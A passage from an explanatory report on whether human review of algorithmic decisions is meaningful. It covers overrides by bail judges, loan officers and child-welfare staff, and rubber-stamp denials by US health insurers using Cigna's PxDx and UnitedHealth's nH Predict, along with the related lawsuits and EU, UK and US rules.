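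When all mistakes do equal harm, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. A reviewer of this software would have to find cases in which it is wrong more than five times as often as usual. If the software were right only 60% of the time, the reviewer would need cases in which it is wrong only slightly more often than usual. So the more accurate the software, the harder it is to improve on its decisions. But if a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong approval, a reviewer should override any refusal that has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

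Reviewers may accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) or disregard it even when following it would give better results (algorithm aversion). The override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer has either tendency or is using good judgement. A reviewer who overrides 2% of recommendations may be careless or have excellent software, and one who overrides 40% may be stubborn or have poor software.

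### Bail judges and a risk score

Sargeant and colleagues warn that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. They base this on *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of American bail judges. The results may not apply to loans, but they are unusually good evidence on whether overrides improve decisions.

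The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again, so the researchers had a clear standard for judging the decisions. They examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges in one large city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, 12% of release recommendations, and 54% of detention recommendations.

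A judge who releases 80 of 100 defendants will probably see more missed court dates and arrests than one who releases 60, even if the first judge has better judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They would compare the judge who releases 80 with an algorithm that releases the 80 defendants it scores as safest. The judge will have detained some of those 80, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores, extrapolating where necessary.

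On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. The study couldn't reliably identify the best individual judges either, because some had decided too few cases for a precise estimate.

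### Overrides in lending

Lenders call it a high-side override when an employee refuses an applicant whose credit score is above the cut-off, and a low-side override when an employee approves one whose score is below it. A lender sees defaults only on the loans it makes, so it can check whether its low-side overrides were right but not its high-side ones.

Bank supervisors treat the override rate as something to investigate. The US Federal Reserve said in its 2011 guidance on model risk that a high rate is often a sign that a model needs revision. It said the same of overrides that consistently improve a model's results, since what the staff know could perhaps be built into the model.

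Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications below its cut-off and employees approve 50 of them, a low-side override rate of 5%. If 4% of those borrowers default, about the same rate as for borrowers just above the cut-off, the employees may be good at finding safe borrowers. Or the cut-off may be too strict, and 50 of the 1,000 chosen at random might have done just as well. The lender could test this by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, if it can afford the losses.

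*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines low-side overrides and other changes that loan officers made to an AI model's recommendations at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Officers decided alone until 2020, and the model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, partly because a cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers more. The model now uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

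The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The average profit was CNY 13,153 per loan, about 9% more than the estimated CNY 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, and their worst losses were larger than their best gains.

The profit gain came mainly from bigger loans. Officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended, on average, at an interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%. Profit rose by only 9%, so each yuan of approved credit earned less than under the AI's terms. The profit figures leave out the officers' pay, but the gain of about CNY 800,000 per officer over the loans in the study may well cover it.

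How much the officers added depends on what borrowers would have done with a smaller credit limit. In an example from the paper, the AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew CNY 100,000, and the company earned CNY 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit the borrower would have drawn half as much, so the AI's terms would have earned CNY 3,491. If the borrower had drawn the full CNY 100,000 at the AI's higher rate, the profit would have been about CNY 6,982, and the officer's changes would have reduced the company's profit. Borrowing did rise almost in proportion to credit limits in the data, but this may be partly because officers gave higher limits to people who wanted to borrow more.

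The study also assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms. For applicants the AI would have refused, it assumes that the company would have lent the money at its average interest rate to others with the same repayment record as these applicants. A default by one of them therefore reduces the AI's estimated profit as well as the officer's, so the study can't show whether officers were right to accept them. However, borrowers rarely failed to repay the principal, and most results held when the researchers excluded loans that defaulted.

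The data include no high-side overrides, where an officer rejects someone the AI approved, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. The company told the researchers that these overrides were rare.

The study is more useful for showing when officers did better or worse, because errors in the estimated profits are less likely to distort those comparisons. The last column of the table shows how much the officers' contribution to profit differed between loans with and without each feature.

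| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference per CNY 100,000 borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +CNY 460 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +CNY 440 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +CNY 220 |
| Officer approves it in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −CNY 230 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −CNY 480 |
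| Officer has fallen behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −CNY 700 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −CNY 1,000 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −CNY 1,470 |

The first three rows are examples of soft information, relevant facts that are hard to enter as data. One officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another learned that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation, which was now finished. A model given only the rising debt might reasonably treat it as a warning.

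Personal ties and targets seem to have made officers too lenient. The company showed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, which gave officers who were behind a reason to approve doubtful loans. The harm from hometown ties outweighed any useful soft information they may have given officers.

Chen and colleagues attribute the last row to algorithm aversion. The AI is especially good at complicated finances, and officers who knew this should have changed its recommendations less for borrowers with several loans. Officers may instead have trusted the AI as much as usual but been worse at assessing these borrowers.

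A randomised trial provides firmer evidence about cause and effect, although it concerns trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that gives suppliers credit scores and recommended credit limits for their customers. They gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider to adjust the recommendations using their own expertise and private information.

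Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommended limits than the control group did, and their customers' credit quality improved more. But the improvement came only from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other customers, the extra discretion made no clear difference. This fits the idea that people add most when the machine has little information.

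When suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risk but also to more future orders. Some overrides that look like mistakes may therefore have been deliberate choices to accept more risk for more sales. The trial was short, and it compared more discretion with less rather than with none, because suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendations to some extent.

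Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found that automated underwriting of car loans did better than human underwriting. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people did worse because they set prices too low to win business and handled complex applications less well. But the study compared people and machines working separately, and an underwriter who sees the machine's recommendation first might do better than either.

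### Child-protection screening

In child-protection screening, staff decide whether to investigate a report that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. This isn't a benefits decision, but researchers have measured overrides in this work better than in any other public service covered here.

Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score that runs from 1 to 20. They also see the caller's allegations and the county's records on the family. For more than a year, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test for automation bias and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

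According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the fault caused the software to miscalculate information about families' previous contact with child welfare services. Staff could still look up the correct information, and they chose to investigate some cases despite a low score. They could read the records and disagree with the score without knowing that the software was broken.

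An online experiment by Sele and Chugunova had the opposite result. People who monitored an algorithm's recommendations and could adjust them were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, which suggests that permission to override doesn't by itself help people spot mistakes. The hotline staff may have done better because they had professional experience and separate records to check.

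*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the Allegheny staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family with a score of 15 or more. The comparison used corrected scores, so the differences include some cases in which staff saw a different score.

| Share of reported children | Black children | White children |
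|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would investigate | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Staff declined to investigate, against the tool | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Staff investigated, against the tool | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Staff actually investigated | 61.8% | 52.8% |

(The 19.5% follows from the paper's totals. Its text gives 29.5%, which seems to be the share of white children whom neither the tool nor the staff would have investigated.)

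Staff disagreed with the tool on 35% of Black children and 37% of white children. Overall, their changes reduced the number of Black children investigated and slightly increased the number of white children investigated. The gap in investigation rates between the two groups was 9 percentage points, compared with 20 under the tool alone and 11.3 before the county introduced the tool.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were better. The tool was more accurate than the staff at predicting whether a child would have another report or enter foster care within two years, which is what it was trained to predict. Staff said they were more concerned with present danger and the details of the allegation. These outcomes are also imperfect measures of harm. An investigation can lead to foster care, so a child may avoid placement partly because nobody investigated.

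Some disagreements were easy to understand. In one case the researchers observed, the tool gave a family a score of 20, the highest possible, largely because of the family's long history with public services. The child was already in custody, and the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. In another case the score was low, but the caseworker wanted to investigate because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine and an earlier report contained a similar allegation.

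A Colorado trial with a sample of 4,681 measured harm to children more directly. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, randomly varied whether teams of social workers could see a similar risk score. When teams could see the score, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the benefit seems to have come from better choices about which families to visit.

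Teams achieved this without investigating more of the children whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, so they were not simply following its score. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them work on a family's history, which left more attention for new allegations and for questions such as who had custody. The families they left alone included some who looked risky on paper but turned out to have little later harm.

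The trial tested whether people do better with an algorithm than without one. It did not compare them with the algorithm working alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result the algorithm could have achieved by itself. The teams with access to the score compared well with that estimate, but the estimate was imprecise. Grimon and Mills also concluded that a rule forcing teams to investigate cases above a certain score was unlikely to help.

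For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings covering 207 reports of maltreatment in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report on average. Those with access to the score discussed the case first, then looked at the score and made a final decision.

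If the score matched their view, caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on. They tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. Systems that escalate mid-range scores therefore send people the cases in which a score like this helps them least.

Teams usually explained away scores that contradicted their view, saying that the tool gave too much weight to old events or couldn't take account of the current allegation. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Both times the team had planned not to investigate and then became more cautious. Scores and decisions were not significantly related.

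The teams may often have been right, even though this looks like algorithm aversion. Only 35% of children with the top score of 20 entered foster care within two years, and the tool didn't take the current report into account. The teams also showed no general hostility to the tool in the transcripts. The order may matter, since a team that has already agreed on a decision has less reason to reconsider than one that sees the score first. But seeing it first could make people more likely to accept it without thinking.

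### What separates good overrides from bad

To overrule the machine correctly, a reviewer usually needs a relevant fact that it doesn't have. In the Chinese loan data, officers did better when they could explain a lawsuit, which the AI couldn't interpret, and worse when they asked for documents it had already processed. Those documents mostly gave officers another chance to misread the same accounts.

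But new information isn't always relevant. The weaker bail judges gave too much weight to facts like an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to court staff's warnings about particular risks. They also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case where someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, which didn't detectably reduce misconduct.

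Angelova and colleagues also surveyed the judges. When setting bail, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. These answers fit the court records, but they come from a small group of judges in one city. Teaching the weaker judges to consider the factors the stronger ones emphasized might help, though nobody has shown that it would.

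Reviewers also need to know what information a recommendation is based on. In Douglas County, some staff expected parents with criminal records to get high scores, but the tool didn't use those records. A team that saw a low score could have wrongly concluded that a parent's record had been included and made little difference. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, staff had helped design the tool and knew what it included. This may partly explain why they used it well, although the trial didn't test that separately.

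Mistaken beliefs about a tool can also lead to overrides. Some Allegheny caseworkers thought that families on public benefits got higher scores. According to the county's documentation, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The caseworkers could still have been right about poorer families overall, since other records linked to poverty might have raised their scores. But someone who adjusts the score downwards for every family on benefits will be wrong about many of them.

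A warning that the software is uncertain can cause similar trouble. Sargeant and colleagues worry that a loan officer who sees a favourable prediction flagged as uncertain might take the flag as a reason to refuse. The flag means only that the prediction could be wrong, not that the applicant is a bad risk. This would be a high-side override, so the lender would have little chance to notice the mistake.

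Incentives affect both how often people override and how well they do it. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its officers on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted, with equal weight on each. Afterwards, hometown ties did less damage, and notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains. But fatigue, apparent algorithm aversion and falling behind colleagues did more damage. The officers may have tried harder to improve on the AI in cases where they had nothing to add. The study compares one half of a year with the other, so something else could also have changed.

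Pressure can change the override rate without improving decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct barely changed. The lower override rate probably reflected fear of bad publicity more than new confidence in the algorithm.

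A recommendation can also make a decision easier to defend. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendations changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can share the blame if it goes wrong, but takes it alone if the algorithm advised against release. Insurers can put much more direct pressure on reviewers to agree.

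Good overrides also take time and attention. The loss during the Chinese lender's busiest hours was fairly small, at about CNY 230 per CNY 100,000 borrowed, and was clear only in the second half of the year. But even then, the officers had about half an hour with each applicant. A reviewer with two minutes may not find the relevant fact at all, even if they would have judged it well.

Many overrides do harm, but banning them all would also prevent the useful ones. According to press reports, Australia removed assessors' power to override the tool it uses to assess older people for aged care. A ban on overrides by the bail judges would have reduced misconduct on average, at the same release rates, but it would also have stopped the 10% who did better than the algorithm from overruling it. In lending, the man with ten months of severance pay would have no way to get a loan, even after an employee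 had understood his situation. Staff who can't override a recommendation also have less reason to record why it was wrong, so the tool's owner would lose a useful warning.

A lender could test its overrides before deciding whether to restrict them. Suppose officers want to approve 400 applicants whom the software would refuse. The lender approves all 400, plus 400 chosen at random from the other refused applicants with similar scores. If 5% of the officers' choices default and 10% of the random ones do, the officers are seeing something the score doesn't capture. If both groups default at 10%, the officers' choices are no better than chance. Repeating the test for different kinds of applicant would show where to keep the officers' discretion. The test costs money and exposes some borrowers to debts they can't repay, so small loans would be the best place to try it.

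## When does human review become a formality?

Review is a formality when the reviewer would make the same decision whatever the case contained. The override rate can't show this, so it is more useful to know how long reviewers spend on a case, whether they open the file and what happens to them if they disagree. The evidence from American health insurance is unusually detailed because journalists obtained internal documents about two of the country's largest insurers, and patients then sued both companies.

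### Fifty claims in ten seconds

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the US$350 bill. A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors who review claims for the company, signed a letter calling the test "not medically necessary". ProPublica, investigating with The Capitol Forum, found that the same doctor had rejected about 60,000 claims in one month.

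Cigna had processed the claim with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Company staff had listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover each test or treatment. The software compares a claim with the list and marks it for denial if the procedure doesn't match the diagnosis. It then sends the claim to a medical director, because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

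According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for those two months. Yet a doctor signed every denial, so Cigna could have reported that it escalated all of them to a person.

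Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company didn't respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers, and it is unclear how many claims PxDx approved.

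The 1.2 seconds show that the doctors added almost nothing, but the denials could still have been right. If the list correctly identified useless tests, a careful doctor would have denied the same claims more slowly. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team behind PxDx, said its purpose was to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful. But the list was wrong about van Terheyden's test. An outside doctor who read the medical record seven months later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

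Quick signatures also made it worthwhile to deny claims that Cigna would otherwise have paid. The company added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that doing so would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about US$2.4 million, or roughly US$135 per denial. Former executives said that a conventional denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, cost a few hundred dollars to process. Even at US$200 each, processing those denials conventionally would have cost about US$3.6 million, more than the estimated savings.

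### Within 1% of the forecast

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital, rather than recommending a denial. It does this by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of six million. The company behind it, NaviHealth, manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020, but other insurers have used it too.

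Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated the tool in 2023, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. One patient was Dolores Millam, who had surgery on a broken leg in 2020. Her doctor ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. She stayed nearly three months and got a bill for almost US$40,000, which a judge later ruled the insurer should pay.

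The forecast was only an average for similar patients, so NaviHealth needed staff to recognise those who would need longer stays. STAT reported that the company instead pressed staff to keep to the forecast. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that NaviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the forecast length and later tightened this to 1%. In its summary published with the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT describes 1% as an overall target and adds that employees could be fired if they didn't comply.

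For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients with that forecast, and the number of days they actually need varies around it with a standard deviation of eight days. Even if the forecast is right on average, chance alone will put the manager's total more than 1% away from the forecast about five times in six. Across 10,000 such patients, the total would be within 1% about 96% of the time. A 1% target could be a sensible check on the forecast for a whole company, but an individual employee could meet it reliably only by making stays fit the prediction.

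UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, therapists or people with similar licences, who may approve care but may not deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. These physicians get eight to twelve weeks of training and, according to the company, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the forecast to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the stay is still necessary.

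Even this limited use could affect patients. If the forecast is 15 days instead of 40, a coordinator might schedule a review much earlier. A physician would then have an earlier chance to end the payments, possibly without ever seeing the forecast.

There is also some evidence that a physician relied on the forecast. In 2019 another insurer used NaviHealth to manage the care of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Records that STAT obtained show a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast when concluding that she had recovered enough to leave. The insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. This was a single case from before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, so it is weak evidence of how often physicians used the forecast this way.

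### Two lawsuits without a verdict

Patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise. The court may never rule on whether particular patients should have received more care.

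The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff. The magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase supports the patients' suspicions, but the finding doesn't separate the effect of the forecast from other changes made when NaviHealth took over the reviews.

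Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case can't go to trial before December 2027, and the patients have until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Those dates may have moved, because the *Minute Entry* (2026) for a September 1 hearing extended the deadline for the patients' experts and required both sides to propose new dates for later steps. The judge also let UnitedHealth amend its defence to argue that the patients can't recover part of their premiums as damages because regulators had reviewed those premiums.

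The California lawsuit against Cigna began in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". The judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs.

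Later that month, the two sides asked the court for a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. According to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) notes that Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, also faces a class action. Potter traces the widely repeated claim of a 90% error rate for nH Predict to the Minnesota complaint, which bases it only on denials that patients challenged.

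### Why reviewers stop disagreeing

Even a conscientious reviewer can miss most mistakes when there is too little time to read the files. Suppose a doctor has eight hours to decide 600 recommended denials, 60 of which are wrong, and needs three minutes to read a file. Reading all of them would take 30 hours. The doctor could read 160, catching about 16 of the 60 mistakes, and sign the other 440 unread.

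If disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, the doctor will catch even fewer mistakes. Suppose the doctor must spend another ten minutes explaining each reversal in writing. That leaves time to read only 120 files and correct about 12 mistakes. A colleague who corrects nothing can finish in minutes and will look far more productive on a report that counts only decisions.

Cigna's doctors received a monthly report showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica doesn't describe any penalty for being slow, so the reports are weaker evidence of pressure than NaviHealth's reported threats of dismissal. NaviHealth's formal procedure made it easier to extend a stay than to end it, because a coordinator could approve more days alone but needed a physician for a denial. A target tied to the forecast could easily have outweighed that, since every extra day a coordinator approved might count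 against them.

Batch approval also means that the doctor never has to decide each patient's case separately. One click approves 50 denials, but to overturn one, the doctor must first notice that something is wrong. If the screen shows only what the software has already used, there may be nothing to notice. Two former Cigna doctors complained that claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A doctor who sees only a diagnosis and a procedure that don't match has no reason to disagree with the denial, however much time is available.

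STAT found that NaviHealth's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time in rehabilitation. These employees had noticed the exceptions but lacked the authority to act on them.

### When a signature counts in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, explain their side and contest the decision.

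The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because a company could pay somebody to approve everything the software produces. Europe's data protection authorities have tried to close it. Their guidance states that a company can't avoid the article by inventing a role for a person, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about the credit agency Schufa. A bank had refused someone a loan after Schufa supplied a poor score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had no good way to challenge the score, since the bank might not know how Schufa had calculated it and Schufa could say it hadn't made a decision.

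At the German banks that use traffic lights, a refusal after a clear red is therefore probably an automated decision, even though an employee delivers it. A risk analyst who handles a yellow application is much more likely to count as the decision-maker. But the court gave no figure for how "strongly" a bank must rely on the score for the decision to count as automated. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with poor scores, its staff may be following the score blindly, or they may have checked each application and found the score nearly always right.

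The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's working conditions more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

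The Act also leaves large gaps. Its high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but doesn't mention decisions on claims. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The German lenders' if-then systems and a lookup list like PxDx might therefore fall outside Article 14, although either could produce the same empty review as a machine-learning model.

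The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also made automated decisions easier to use by allowing most of them as long as people are told, can object and can get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. An employee who signs 50 decisions in ten seconds would surely fail the test, while the DWP employees who decide on flagged benefit advances without seeing the risk rating would have a good chance of passing it.

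### What American insurers must do

Federal rules issued in 2023 require a physician or another professional with relevant expertise to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical necessity. CMS explained in February 2024 that an algorithm may assist with the decision, but the insurer must consider the individual patient's condition and can't end payment for a nursing home stay solely because of its predicted length. By UnitedHealth's account, its process already met that standard, while the plaintiffs' account implies that the company would have had to change its practice. A regulator would need to see how physicians reached their decisions to know which account was true.

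Several states have passed laws of their own:

| State | Main rule for insurers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; a qualified clinician must decide | January 2025 |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part | September 2025 |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each denial individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | July 2026 |

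Arizona's rule comes closest to describing what went wrong with PxDx, because it concerns what the doctor does and not just whose name is on the letter. But state laws like these generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to large employers that pay workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Congress was considering AI legislation in May 2026, when KFF published *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*.

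The federal government has begun testing AI in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval for treatment. Potter puts the number of requests for advance approval in 2023 at fewer than 400,000, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Providers can skip the request, but Medicare then reviews the claim before paying. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse.

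The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for inappropriate care. If a company's share is 10% and its clinician is unsure about a US$5,000 procedure, the company earns US$500 if the clinician refuses it and nothing if the clinician approves it. CMS says it will adjust payments for quality and audit the companies' decisions. Those checks could matter more than the clinician's signature, because the clinician works for a business that gains from refusals. The arrangement could still help patients if it prevents procedures that wouldn't benefit them.

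### Can a duty to review work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others emphasise the reviewer's discretion to override the algorithm, and the strictest require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most research suggests they can't reliably do this.

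Green also argues that if a law permits an algorithm as long as a person oversees it, an agency can use a bad algorithm by adding an ineffective overseer. The law then makes the algorithm appear safe, and the agency or the vendor can blame a junior employee when it fails. Green would require the agency to present evidence in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval for both. The proposal doesn't ban algorithms or remove people from decisions.

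Green wrote about governments, but PxDx fits the second problem well. When Cigna designed the system, state laws already required doctors to review denials. A former executive who helped conceive it said some colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the legal department had approved it. The doctor's signature did little to protect patients, but it let Cigna present the output of a matching list as a doctor's judgment.

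The first part of Green's argument is more open to challenge, because reviewers work under such different conditions. Allegheny's hotline staff were less likely to follow faulty risk scores, and the Colorado trial, which came out after Green's article, found that teams with a score protected children better. These reviewers had time, their own information and the authority to disagree. Cigna's doctors apparently lacked at least the time and the information. But good conditions don't guarantee good review, since the bail judges had considerable authority and mostly made things worse.

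A strict duty can also help without catching any mistakes, by making careless denials unprofitable. If Cigna had been required to spend a few hundred dollars on a real review of each nerve test, it would probably have kept paying for most of them. Some of those tests would have been unnecessary, and policyholders would ultimately have shared the cost, but patients would no longer have received denials that saved Cigna money only because nobody read the file.

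A regulator needs more than a signed letter to enforce such a duty. Computer logs can show whether the reviewer opened the file and for how long, and they would have exposed a 1.2-second average immediately. But a company could respond by telling its doctors to leave each file open for two minutes. A test using planted cases would be harder to game. Suppose a regulator secretly adds 200 claims that clearly deserve payment to the denials awaiting signature, and cancels any resulting denial before it reaches a patient. A doctor who catches 150 of them is reviewing the claims. A doctor who signs all 200 denials, even after leaving each file open for two minutes, probably detects fewer than 1.5% of such errors.

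## Do appeals catch what escalation missed?

An appeal is an escalation that the affected person starts after the decision. It doesn't depend on the software flagging the case as uncertain, because the person who lost money, a post or a treatment can ask for a review. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses. (Meta also used the term in its cross-check programme for posts that reviewers cleared before anyone had appealed.) Overturn rates on social media and in American health insurance are often high, but they are a poor measure of how many wrong decisions remain.

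### 165 million complaints

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, people in the EU appealed about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

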